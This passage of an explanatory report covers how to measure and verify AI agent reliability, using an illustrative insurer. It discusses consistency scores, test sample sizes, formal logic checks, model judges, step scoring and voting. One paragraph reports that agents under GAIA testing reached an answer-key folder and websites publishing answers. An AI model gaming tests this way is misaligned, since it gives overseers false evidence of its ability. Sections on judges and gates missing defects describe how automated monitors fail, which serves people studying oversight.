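Outcome consistency improved little and ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 on the dashboard. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The GAIA scores also show that consistency and accuracy are separate. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the agent with 12.9% accuracy consistently failed most tasks, so it has the same outcome consistency (0.84) as the agent with 79.2% accuracy.

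The agent with 79.2% accuracy also has the lowest AUROC of all 15, at 57%. Its predictability score was 0.80, but by the formula it would have scored about 0.84 if it had stated 79% confidence every time.

Most agents coped well with technical faults but less well with new wording. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults, while scores for paraphrases ranged from 0.66 to 1. The fault test was milder than it sounds because, in the study's published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding, so only about a tenth of the injected faults, or roughly 2% of calls, would reach the agent as errors.

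The gap between the two trends also depends partly on how the scores are calculated. A poor agent can earn a high reliability score by failing consistently, which leaves less room for improvement than on the accuracy scale. Using only five runs also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. The agent in the first table has a true outcome consistency of 0.36, but over five runs it would score about 0.49 on average, because a short series often splits more unevenly between successes and failures than the agent's true success rate would suggest. The low scores on individual measures are therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the difference in slope between accuracy and overall reliability.

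Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work. They tested agents on each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another could give different results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at a setting that maximises accuracy. With only 26 airline tasks, the choice of tasks also gives a measured accuracy of 80% a standard error of up to about 8 percentage points.

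### Whether better models make reliability redundant

Unless they are always right, two models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a business, as the steady and erratic agents do. One objection to this approach is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, because a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by claiming full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

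The objection is stronger for consistency than this reply suggests, because inconsistency shrinks well before accuracy reaches 100%. If an agent averages 99%, its true outcome consistency must be at least 0.98², or about 0.96, no matter how its errors are distributed. But high average accuracy doesn't limit harm in the same way. At 99%, the insurer in the example would still make 100 wrong decisions a month, and all of them could be wrongful refusals. The average also wouldn't measure how the agent handles claims phrased in ways the test didn't include.

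How soon agents will get there is also in dispute. In their essay on an earlier draft of the study, Rabanser and colleagues calculated that agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They rejected that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, though they listed this expectation among the things they could be wrong about. For now, the best average success rate in *E-Bench* is 73.79%, so a business that uses such agents for multi-step work still has to ask how they fail.

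### How errors compound over many steps

An agent that works in several steps needs each step to be much more reliable than the task as a whole. If every step must succeed and errors are independent, the task's success rate is the success rate of one step raised to the power of the number of steps. A 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 98% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would need about 99.95% reliability per step.

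The illustrative insurer's agent gets 95% of claims right. If it took 20 independent steps per claim, it would be right on about 99.7% of steps, so a verifier that checks each step would be looking for errors that occur about once in 400 steps. If the verifier also wrongly flagged 1% of correct steps, it would flag at least one step in 18% of claims in which every step was correct.

Real errors are seldom independent. An agent that misreads the policy at the start may get every later step wrong, so its errors cluster in fewer claims and more claims succeed than the formula predicts. An agent may also notice and correct a mistake. However, one early mistake can make later steps harder, so long tasks fail more often than single-step tests suggest. The formula is useful for rough planning, but only tests on complete claims can establish how often the agent gets a claim right.

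The same arithmetic applies to a series of separate claims. With an accuracy of 99%, the chance of getting 100 claims in a row right is 37%. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) define reliability similarly, as the probability of failure-free operation over a given number of future tasks. They assume that tasks are independent, which suits a model that starts each one in a fresh session, but they warn that this assumption fails for agents whose tasks are linked through memory or tools. An insurer can come closer to meeting this assumption by making the agent start each claim without memory of the last.

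### How many test cases a target needs

Suppose the insurer wants evidence that its agent decides at least 99% of claims correctly. It tests the agent on n independent claims and finds no errors. If the agent's true success rate were 99%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of n, and it would be lower for a worse agent. The insurer needs at least 299 claims to bring this chance below 5%.

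| Success rate to demonstrate | Claims needed, with no failures, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same numbers, so each tenfold cut in the error rate requires about ten times as many cases. The 95% confidence means that an agent below the target would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that passed has a 95% chance of meeting the target.

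Good agents will often fail this test. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% makes half the errors the insurer would allow, yet it has a 22% chance of deciding 299 claims without a mistake. The insurer could plan a test that permits one error, but it would need 473 claims to support the same 99% target. It has to fix both numbers in advance, because a tester who keeps adding claims until the result looks good will eventually pass some agents that miss the target.

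Setting separate targets for different errors changes how much testing is needed. The invented limit of five wrongful refusals in 10,000 claims is a rate of 0.05%. To support it with a random sample of all claims, the insurer would need to test 5,990 without finding a wrongful refusal. That is more than half a month's claims, and someone would have to establish the right decision for each. The insurer could instead test only the refusals. If the agent refuses 1,000 claims a month, also an illustrative figure, the limit allows 0.5% of refusals to be wrong, and 598 randomly chosen refusals without a mistake would be enough. The insurer would then also have to monitor the number of refusals, since twice as many at the same error rate would mean twice as many wrongly refused customers.

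Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the most demanding targets. Rabanser and colleagues describe aviation certification as aiming for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same calculation, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying.

### When a clean test result misleads

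The calculation assumes that the test claims resemble the claims the agent will decide. Engineers call the mix of inputs a system receives in use its operational profile, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can't establish reliability when the benchmark's mix differs from the user's. Suppose the agent is right on 99% of ordinary claims and 90% of storm claims. If storms account for 5% of claims, it makes 145 errors per 10,000 claims. If they account for 40% in a stormy month, the same agent makes 460. The insurer should draw its test claims at random from recent files, test rare but serious types separately, and recalculate when the mix shifts.

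Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability can yet apply to agents in general, because nobody can list all the tasks an open-ended agent will meet or say exactly what counts as a failure. Both problems are smaller for an insurer, which can use years of past claims to estimate the mix an agent will handle and can often tell from the contract which decision is right.

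Repeated runs do not replace new cases. If the insurer runs 60 claims five times each, it has 300 results but only 60 independent claims. The steady agent would give the same answer to each claim all five times, so the insurer would learn nothing from the extra runs about the agent's accuracy on other claims.

The answer key can also be wrong. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had errors such as incorrect answers or ambiguous instructions. Removing those tasks raised accuracy significantly across the models. Even rare errors can make a correct agent fail a test that permits no failures. If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, an agent that decides every claim correctly has a 95% chance of at least one apparent failure in 299 claims. Testers will probably discover such errors when they investigate the failure. They are less likely to notice when a wrong decision matches a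 wrong key, because few people investigate a pass. To find these cases, a second handler could review a random sample of passes without seeing the agent's answer.

Agents may also find the answers to a test. While checking their GAIA tests, the Princeton researchers found that agents had access to a folder containing the answer key, and in many cases had gone straight to websites that published the answers. The researchers closed these routes before running the final version. An insurer would make the equivalent mistake if it left the original handler's decision in a claim file used for testing.

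Finally, a test result applies only to the system that was tested. The supplier may replace the model, or the insurer may edit the agent's instructions or connect a new tool. Rabanser and colleagues warn that even minor changes to a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour. After 2,995 correct decisions, the insurer has good evidence about only one version of its agent. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the insurer may not know when that evidence no longer applies, so its contract with the supplier should require either a fixed version or enough warning to test the new one.

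## Checking answers with formal logic

Tests on past claims can show how often an agent is right, but not whether it is right about the current claim. A formal check examines each answer separately. It translates the policy and the answer into logical statements and passes them to a solver, a program that uses exact methods to determine whether one statement follows from others.

### One claim, step by step

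Suppose a home insurance policy contains the rule "storm damage is covered if reported within 30 days and the roof is under 20 years old". A policyholder with a 22-year-old roof reports damage on day 28. The insurer's agent drafts a reply telling her that the damage is covered because she reported it in time.

Before any claims arrive, a person or a language model writes the rule with named variables:

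covered if and only if (report_day ≤ 30 and roof_age < 20)

A language model then translates the agent's reply into premises and a conclusion. The premises are report_day = 28 and, from the claim file, roof_age = 22, and the conclusion is that "covered" is true. The solver checks whether the rule, the premises and the conclusion can all be true together. They cannot, because the rule requires roof_age to be under 20 for coverage, so the reply contradicts the policy.

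To prove that a conclusion follows from the premises, the solver assumes the conclusion is false and searches for a way to make all the premises true. If there is none, the conclusion follows from them. If the premises allow both the conclusion and its opposite, the answer is undetermined.

| Agent's reply | Facts supplied | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Day 28, roof 22 years old | Contradictory |
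| Not covered | Day 28, roof 22 years old | Consistent, and follows from the rule |
| Covered | Day 28, roof age missing | Undetermined: true for a 15-year-old roof, false for a 22-year-old one |

Even this short rule needs interpretation. The policy uses the word "if", and a literal translation would be "if the report is on time and the roof is under 20, the damage is covered". That version leaves open whether damage to older roofs is covered, so the solver would classify the first reply as undetermined instead of contradictory. Whoever codes the rule has to recognise that the insurer also meant "only if".

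### The translation gap

Suppose the 30 days start when the policyholder discovers the damage under the contract, but start at the storm under the coded rule. The mistake doesn't affect the claim for the 22-year-old roof, because the insurer can refuse that claim under either version.

Another policyholder has a 12-year-old roof. A storm damages it on May 1 while she is abroad. She discovers the damage on May 11 and reports it on June 5, 25 days after discovering it and 35 days after the storm. The agent refuses the claim, and the solver proves that the refusal follows from the coded rule. The contract covers her, so the refusal is wrongful even though the proof is valid.

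A formal check guarantees a conclusion only if the coded rules match the contract, the translation matches the agent's answer, and the input facts are true. The solver verifies only that the conclusion follows from those rules and facts. *CPUNeSy* (2026), a study of systems that combine language models with logic, warns that a model can misread a contract or clinical note even when the later inference passes verification.

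In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied translations into logic that run without error and produce the expected verdict but have the wrong meaning. They proved that a check which looks only at the verdict can't distinguish these from correct translations with the same verdict, so its AUROC is 50%. They then trained a language model to compare the original text with the logic, which achieved an AUROC of 96.1%, though this model can also make mistakes.

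Exact translation into formal logic is difficult for small models. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) tested models on FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in everyday English. Their best model, trained for the task, matched the reference translation on its first attempt 44% of the time, compared with 16% for the same model without this training. When the trained model made ten attempts, at least one matched for 55% of problems. Larger models may do better, and a reasonable translation can differ from the reference, but these results are a reason not to trust a single translation.

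There is usually no reference translation to compare against. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose translating the logic back into English, translating that English into logic again, and using a formal tool to compare the two logical versions. Disagreement reveals a problem, but the check can miss a mistake in the first translation. If that translation wrongly counts the 30 days from the storm, the English version will read "within 30 days of the storm", and the second translation will agree with the first. On Singh and colleagues' data, a check of this kind had an AUROC of only 57.8%.

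Sometimes the policy itself is ambiguous. "Reported within 30 days" could mean 30 days from the storm or from the discovery of the damage, and *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) notes that a language model may choose one reading without flagging the ambiguity. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a method that certifies a translation if it is equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the sentence, and abstains when the check is inconclusive. Such a certificate could rule out a nonsensical translation of the storm rule, but it could not establish which of the two readings the insurer's contract adopts.

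### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its formal checking service, Automated Reasoning checks, generally available in August 2025. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and makes a similar claim in its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). Neither identifies the test data or gives the share of correct responses that the service fails to approve.

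A customer uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and rules. The customer can read these in structured English, test them and correct them. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions. A solver then checks whether the translations agree. By default, the service reports an ambiguous translation unless all three agree.

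If they agree, the solver tests the answer against the rules. The service returns "valid" if the answer follows from the rules, "invalid" if it contradicts them and "satisfiable" if the rules leave it undetermined. It returns "impossible" if the premises conflict with the rules. The service also supplies the relevant rules or example scenarios. It doesn't block answers, so the customer's software has to decide what to do with the result.

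The developers' research paper illustrates the benefit with an invented park. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can enter in the low season, and a chatbot replies that she can't. Her ticket costs $35.75 after the 40% senior discount, a processing fee and tax. But the park sells $1 credits for 60 cents each. Using credits cuts her discount to 25%, but if she buys 15, her total falls to about $35.34, so she can get in. Two Claude models judged the chatbot's answer correct. The solver found the combination with credits and returned "satisfiable".

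Asking a language model to reason in formal notation does not replace the solver. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that, in a comparison on legal reasoning, language models reasoning over formal rules had the best accuracy but misread some rules and added unstated assumptions. The solver was more conservative because it accepted only what strictly followed.

### What "up to 99%" measures

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published evidence for Amazon's claim. It appeared three months after the launch and reported more than 99% "soundness". A fuller version by An, Bayless and colleagues defines soundness as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals.

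The test used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often depend on conditions. The researchers took 377 correct answers and added 186 that the service should not approve. They made most of these by editing correct answers, for example by deleting a necessary condition or reversing a yes or no. They ran each of the 563 cases three times, for 1,689 decisions. The service wrongly approved 10 of these, giving a soundness of 99.4%.

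However, the service approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers (14.9%), a figure reported in the paper as recall. If recall instead means the share of errors flagged, it was 98.2%, with a false alarm rate of 85.1%. Overall accuracy was 42.4%.

A service that approved nothing would have perfect soundness, and An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises the score. Soundness also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. At the illustrative insurer, where 5% of decisions are wrong, a service that approved every decision without checking it would score 95%.

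| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, all three translations agree | 10 | 169 |
| Amazon's checks, two of three agree | 14 | 191 |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 27 | 317 |
| Three language-model judgements, all agree | 30 | 366 |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based system | 1 | 75 |

With a single translation, Amazon's checks performed much like three language-model judgements made without a solver. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals by almost two thirds, but also cut correct approvals by almost half. This suggests that translation limits the service more than logic does.

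If the default rates held for the illustrative insurer's 10,000 monthly claims, the service would approve about 1,420 correct decisions and 9 wrong ones. The residual error, the share of accepted decisions that are still wrong, would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. But the other 8,571 claims, about six-sevenths of the total, would need revision or a human handler.

An and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a false approval in a regulated industry is far worse than an unnecessary referral. A chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise its answer. In a trial with policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service approved from 9% to 46%. The same service checked the revisions, though, so some of the newly approved answers may have been wrong.

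There are other reasons for caution about the 99%. The ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four cases, because the researchers ran each case three times. They note that mechanical edits may not resemble the mistakes real chatbots make. Their version of the data is not public, and no independent benchmark of the service appears to exist. *The cure?* (2025), an article by the consultancy tecRacer, gives a practitioner's view of the service and warns that "It is complicated!"

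### Checking each reasoning step

Amazon's service checks an answer against rules prepared in advance. VeriCoT, a research method from the University of Pennsylvania and AWS, checks each step in a model's chain of thought and builds its list of premises as it goes, without needing a pre-coded policy.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, describe a benefits claim for Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent. The model's chain of thought states that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. VeriCoT translates this step into logic, and a solver tests whether it contradicts or follows from the earlier statements. It does neither, because those statements give only his birth year. A language model then looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense, and proposes that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The solver confirms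 that the step now follows.

If VeriCoT finds no suitable premise for a step, it marks the step as ungrounded. It can also mark a step as contradictory or untranslatable. For an insurer, the list of premises could be more useful than the verdict. If a refusal depends on the assumption that a homeowner always notices a leak within a week, that assumption would appear in the list, and a claims handler could reject it.

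Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on US tax law (LegalBench-SARA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and artificial rule puzzles (ProofWriter). They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the translation. The last two columns below are calculated from their published figures.

| Data | Correct answers overall | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers that passed | Wrong answers that passed |
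|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 17% | 10% |
| Biomedical | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 26% | 21% |
| Rule puzzles | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 56% | 11% |

Passing the check was a strong sign of a correct answer on the rule puzzles, where everything relevant is already a fact or a rule. Wrong answers to biomedical questions passed almost as often as correct ones, so passing was weak evidence that an answer was correct. Even in tax law, 13% of the answers that passed were wrong, although the solver had found that every step followed from its premises.

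These figures don't fully measure how well VeriCoT works, since it may rightly reject bad reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer. A newer model might also translate reasoning into logic better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024. But Feng and colleagues accept that the method can't guarantee that the translation or the premises are correct, since both come from a language model. A chain of thought can also be logically valid without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

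When a step fails, either the reasoning or the translation may be wrong. *SymDiag* (2026) tries to tell which by translating each step into formal logic and also restating it, then flagging steps where the two versions imply different things. An insurer would need to know which is wrong before sending an answer back for revision, because rewriting sound reasoning won't fix a bad translation.

### Proof assistants and the specification

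Mathematicians can avoid much of the translation problem by writing both theorems and proofs in the formal language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean. A part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of the proof. When a mathematician writes the theorem in Lean, nobody has to translate it from English, and a proof that passes the check establishes exactly that statement.

The formal statement can still differ from what its author meant. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), Yin notes that when a language model writes the statements, Lean's kernel checks the proofs but not the choice of statements. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that uses Lean to check students' ordinary-language proofs, has the same problem. Its evaluators judged separately whether the formal version preserved what the student wrote and whether the system's verdict was accurate.

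Businesses face this problem whenever they turn a policy into code. *interwhen* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes a formal specification of a policy, then a Lean program and a proof that the program matches the specification. With the proof, people don't have to inspect the program, but someone still has to compare the specification with the policy and look for conflicting rules.

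At an insurer, that person should understand the contract, because a programmer may not know whether the 30 days start when the storm hits or when the damage is discovered. The work can be considerable. Amazon's system produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from one 274-page document.

Human review improved the results in a case study by An and colleagues on Ryanair's refund policy. The automatic version included the general rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but it missed exceptions in later sections, such as the one for passengers denied boarding. Reviewers also found real ambiguities, such as what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel. After several person-hours of work, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong ones, down from 2. But with only 18 wrong answers tested, the true rate of wrong approvals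 could still be as high as 15%, and only about a third of the tests were held out from the review.

AWS recommends two types of test in *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*. Scenarios generated from the coded rules help a reviewer judge whether the rules are right, and questions with sample answers test the translation. But if the storm rule has no variable for the date of discovery, no scenario generated from it will include that date. To find that omission, the insurer needs cases from outside the code, such as past claims that an experienced handler decided using the contract itself.

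### Which tasks can become rules

Formal checks suit tasks in which explicit conditions determine the outcome. AWS suggests using them for mortgage approvals, insurance eligibility and employee benefits in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* Air Canada's bereavement fare policy would also be suitable. Quality management in drug and medical-device manufacturing already runs on formally modelled workflows, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026), so part of the specification exists before anyone adds an agent.

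Some of these tasks don't need a language model. If the insurer stores the relevant dates and the roof's age as data, ordinary software can apply the storm rule. A formal check is more useful when the agent writes free text, because the agent may promise something in the letter that the calculation does not support.

Other instructions are too vague to code, such as "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction", two examples from *interwhen*. A business could replace the first with a two-hour limit, but it would then be checking a different rule. *PolicyGuard* (2026) notes that company policies may also rely on examples, preferred positions and exceptions. A literal translation of an example can capture its wording but miss its purpose.

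Many insurance decisions combine rules with judgement:

| Question | Can a coded rule settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the customer report the damage within 30 days of discovering it? | Yes, if the dates are right |
| Is the payout within the policy limit? | Yes, if the amounts are right |
| Was the leak sudden or gradual? | Only after someone has interpreted the evidence |
| Did the customer take reasonable care of the roof? | Not unless the contract defines reasonable care |

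*PolicyGuard* handles such mixtures by having a language model answer narrow questions about a document and cite supporting text. Coded logic then determines whether the document complies with the policy. For the ruined kitchen floor, an insurer could have a model read the plumber's report and answer "sudden" or "gradual", then have a solver apply the exclusion. The solver would apply it reliably, but the decision would still be wrong if the model misread the report. AWS warns of a similar limit, using the example of a student who justifies late homework with a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the service may return "valid".

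## Checking answers with other models, repeated runs and coded tests

A logical solver can't decide whether a plumber's report describes a sudden leak or a gradual one, but an insurer can automatically check an agent's reading of the report in less rigorous ways. A second language model can judge the answer, or a specially trained model can score each reasoning step. The agent can decide the same claim several times and take a majority vote. Ordinary software can test parts of the output, such as whether an invoice adds up. None of these methods proves that a decision is right, so their value depends on how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they flag by mistake.

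### What recall and false alarms mean for 10,000 claims

Suppose the illustrative insurer adds a verifier with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. Of 10,000 claims a month, the agent decides 500 wrongly. The verifier flags 400 of these, along with 950 of the 9,500 correct decisions. Of the 1,350 flagged decisions, 400 (30%) are wrong. Of the 8,650 decisions the verifier accepts, 100 (1.2%) are wrong.

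If e is the agent's error rate, r the verifier's recall and f its false alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are real = e·r ÷ (e·r + (1 − e)·f)

residual error = e·(1 − r) ÷ (e·(1 − r) + (1 − e)·(1 − f))

| Illustrative case | Flags | Flags that are real | Accepted claims | Accepted claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% errors, 80% recall, 10% false alarms | 1,350 | 30% | 8,650 | 1.2% |
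| False alarms fall to 5% | 875 | 46% | 9,125 | 1.1% |
| Recall rises to 95% | 1,425 | 33% | 8,575 | 0.3% |
| The agent's errors fall to 1% | 1,070 | 7% | 8,930 | 0.2% |

The number of errors that get through depends mostly on recall, and the workload depends mostly on the false alarm rate. The last row shows that when the agent improves and the verifier stays the same, nearly all the flags become false.

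The insurer can estimate its agent's error rate for the current month from the flag rate. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, give the relation used at Meta, where they work. The flag rate equals f + (r − f)·e, where f is the false alarm rate, r is recall and e is the agent's error rate. In the first row, 10% + 70% × 5% is 13.5%. If the flag rate rose to 17% while recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the agent's error rate would have doubled to 10%. Luo and Gao call r − f the net detection rate. A verifier that flags right and wrong decisions equally often has a net detection rate of zero, so its flags give no information about the error rate. The insurer has to measure r and f again whenever the agent, the judge or the mix of claims changes.

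### A second model as judge

A judge is a language model that receives an answer and instructions for assessing it. It can weigh evidence that no coded rule covers, but it can assess only what it receives. *trajectory-judge* (2026) measured this limit on a simulated support desk by inserting a fault into one step of otherwise correct runs, then giving a judge the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge had the same text as for the clean runs. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the clean runs just as often, so its net detection rate was zero.

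Giving the judge every step raised the figure to 69 points, even though the judge's instructions mentioned only the reply. When instructed to check each step, the judge separated faulty runs from clean ones perfectly. An insurer's judge that reads only the refusal letter likewise can't determine whether the agent opened the plumber's report.

The judge also needs the business's own facts, because a promise to deliver in three days may be true for one merchant and false for another. In the system that Luo and Gao describe, every judge uses the same store of each merchant's prices, catalogue and procedures, and answers one narrow question, such as whether the agent invented a fact. Fixed rules then combine the verdicts and separate the agent's failures from gaps in the merchant's data, which a better model can't fill. The refusal based on a file with a missing document would count as a gap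 in the data.

Published rates of agreement between model judges and humans vary widely with the task. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge agreed with a human on 98% to 100% of answers, but it was given the correct answer, which is not yet available for a new claim. Two judges in *ParaAgent* (2026) agreed with human labels on 76% to 89% of verdicts, depending on which quality they assessed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which used a Polish legal exam, a model's grades differed substantially from those of human examiners. A high agreement rate can also hide poor recall of errors, since a judge that approves every answer catches no errors but is still right whenever the agent is right.

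Automated checks may report few of an agent's defects to the people who need to act on them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the built-in judge of a live food-ordering agent made by their own company, Lumivate. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of test conversations, of which the automated release gate had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had caught. Most of the missed defects depended on more than one message. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy halfway through and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. Judging the agent's response requires comparing the allergy with the items already in the cart.

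Despite these results, the judge did note a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword, so nobody knows how many were right. Of those notes, 114 described faults in the cart or the confirmation step, but the judge's score sheet had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. The gate didn't use the scores anyway. It stopped a conversation only if the agent crashed or failed a hard-coded test. An insurer should therefore measure recall at the point where a flag holds up a payment.

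A judge also tends to pass mistakes it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which covers financial applications, concludes that a judge is a structured evaluator, "not a source of truth", and recommends calibrating its scores against human ratings.

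### Scoring each step

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution, usually as the probability that the step is correct. In the refusal that gave the 20 days and the 30-day limit accurately but concluded that the customer was late, a good process reward model would give the last step a low score, and a handler would know where to look. The model evaluates only the written steps, so it can miss a relevant document that the agent never mentioned, and its scores don't show whether the steps reflect what led to the decision.

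Most measurements come from mathematics. On the ProcessBench benchmark, the checker must identify the first wrong step or state that there is none. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the usual F1 score as the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on faulty solutions and one on correct ones. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower accuracy, so a checker that is right on 80% of correct solutions and 20% of faulty ones scores 32%, although the ordinary average is 50%.

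Models check solutions less accurately as problems get harder. For one training method in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), F1 dropped from 51.8% on school mathematics to 23.1% on olympiad-level problems. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found the same pattern in two small general-purpose models used as judges. Given 200 faulty solutions at each level, the models named the first wrong step in about half of the school problems and a third of the olympiad ones, while random guessing would succeed about a fifth of the time. Larger models may do better. The test included no correct solutions, so it did not measure the false alarm rate.

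Labeling is a further obstacle, because someone has to mark individual steps as right or wrong. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically generated labels had a very low F1, and the best result came from a model with large-scale step labels. An insurer would probably have to pay experienced handlers to label its own claims. It should also test whether adding harmless steps to a letter changes the scores, since *EST-PRM* (2026) found that the scores of five public step checkers shifted under changes that did not affect correctness.

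Step scores may be more useful for choosing between several attempts than for approving one. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, filtering runs by their final answer and then by their step scores improved the choice of run for every agent tested.

### The case for voting

A business can also run its agent several times on one claim and accept the majority answer. Researchers call this self-consistency when a single model produces all the answers. The method needs no labels and no trained verifier, but it removes only errors that differ between runs. The steady and erratic agents described earlier both average 80%. A majority vote over five runs raises the erratic agent to 94% but leaves the steady agent, which repeats its mistakes, at 80%.

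Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make an ambitious case for voting. Their system, developed at Lyzr Research, splits a task into small actions and runs each one five times across different models. It groups equivalent answers and takes the largest group. If each run has a 5% chance of error, independent of the others, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is:

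10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.116%

The insurer in the example would then make about 12 wrong decisions a month instead of 500. Patel and colleagues claim an error rate of 3.4 per million actions with up to 13 runs, the "Six Sigma" standard in manufacturing.

The calculation for five runs holds only if their errors are independent. Suppose that all five runs fail together on 1% of claims, perhaps because every model misreads the same exclusion. On the other claims they fail independently, at a rate that keeps each run's overall error rate at 5%. The majority is then wrong on about 1.06% of claims, or 106 a month. Adding runs could remove only the 0.06 percentage points that come from independent errors.

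Patel and colleagues do consider shared errors. They report a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of different model families, and they give an upper bound for the error of a vote when the correlation is ρ:

(1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ × (error of one run)

With five runs and a correlation of 0.08, the bound is about 0.5%, or 5,000 errors per million. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 0.4%. Either figure is a large improvement on 5%, but more than a thousand times the advertised 3.4 per million. The paper also claims that 11 runs could meet the Six Sigma standard with a correlation as high as 0.99. This contradicts its own results, which require 13 runs even when errors are independent.

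The figure of 3.4 errors per million doesn't appear to be a count of observed errors either. According to the paper's appendix, the error rates follow directly from the binomial formula, but for 13 independent runs with a 5% error rate, that formula gives about 1.0 per million. The system's published procedure starts with five runs and adds more only if fewer than 60% agree, so four matching wrong answers out of five would pass immediately. If errors are independent, four of the five runs would be wrong about 30 times per million. The developers would need to test roughly 880,000 actions without an error to demonstrate a rate of 3.4 per million with 95% confidence.

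Patel and colleagues concede that voting can't correct a mistake that all the models share. Whether their approach suits a business therefore depends on how common such mistakes are.

### How often models make the same mistake

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and design, which suggests that two leading products may be less diverse than they seem.

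Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel on a task close to checking whether a document supports a statement. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that carry the same information:

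effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

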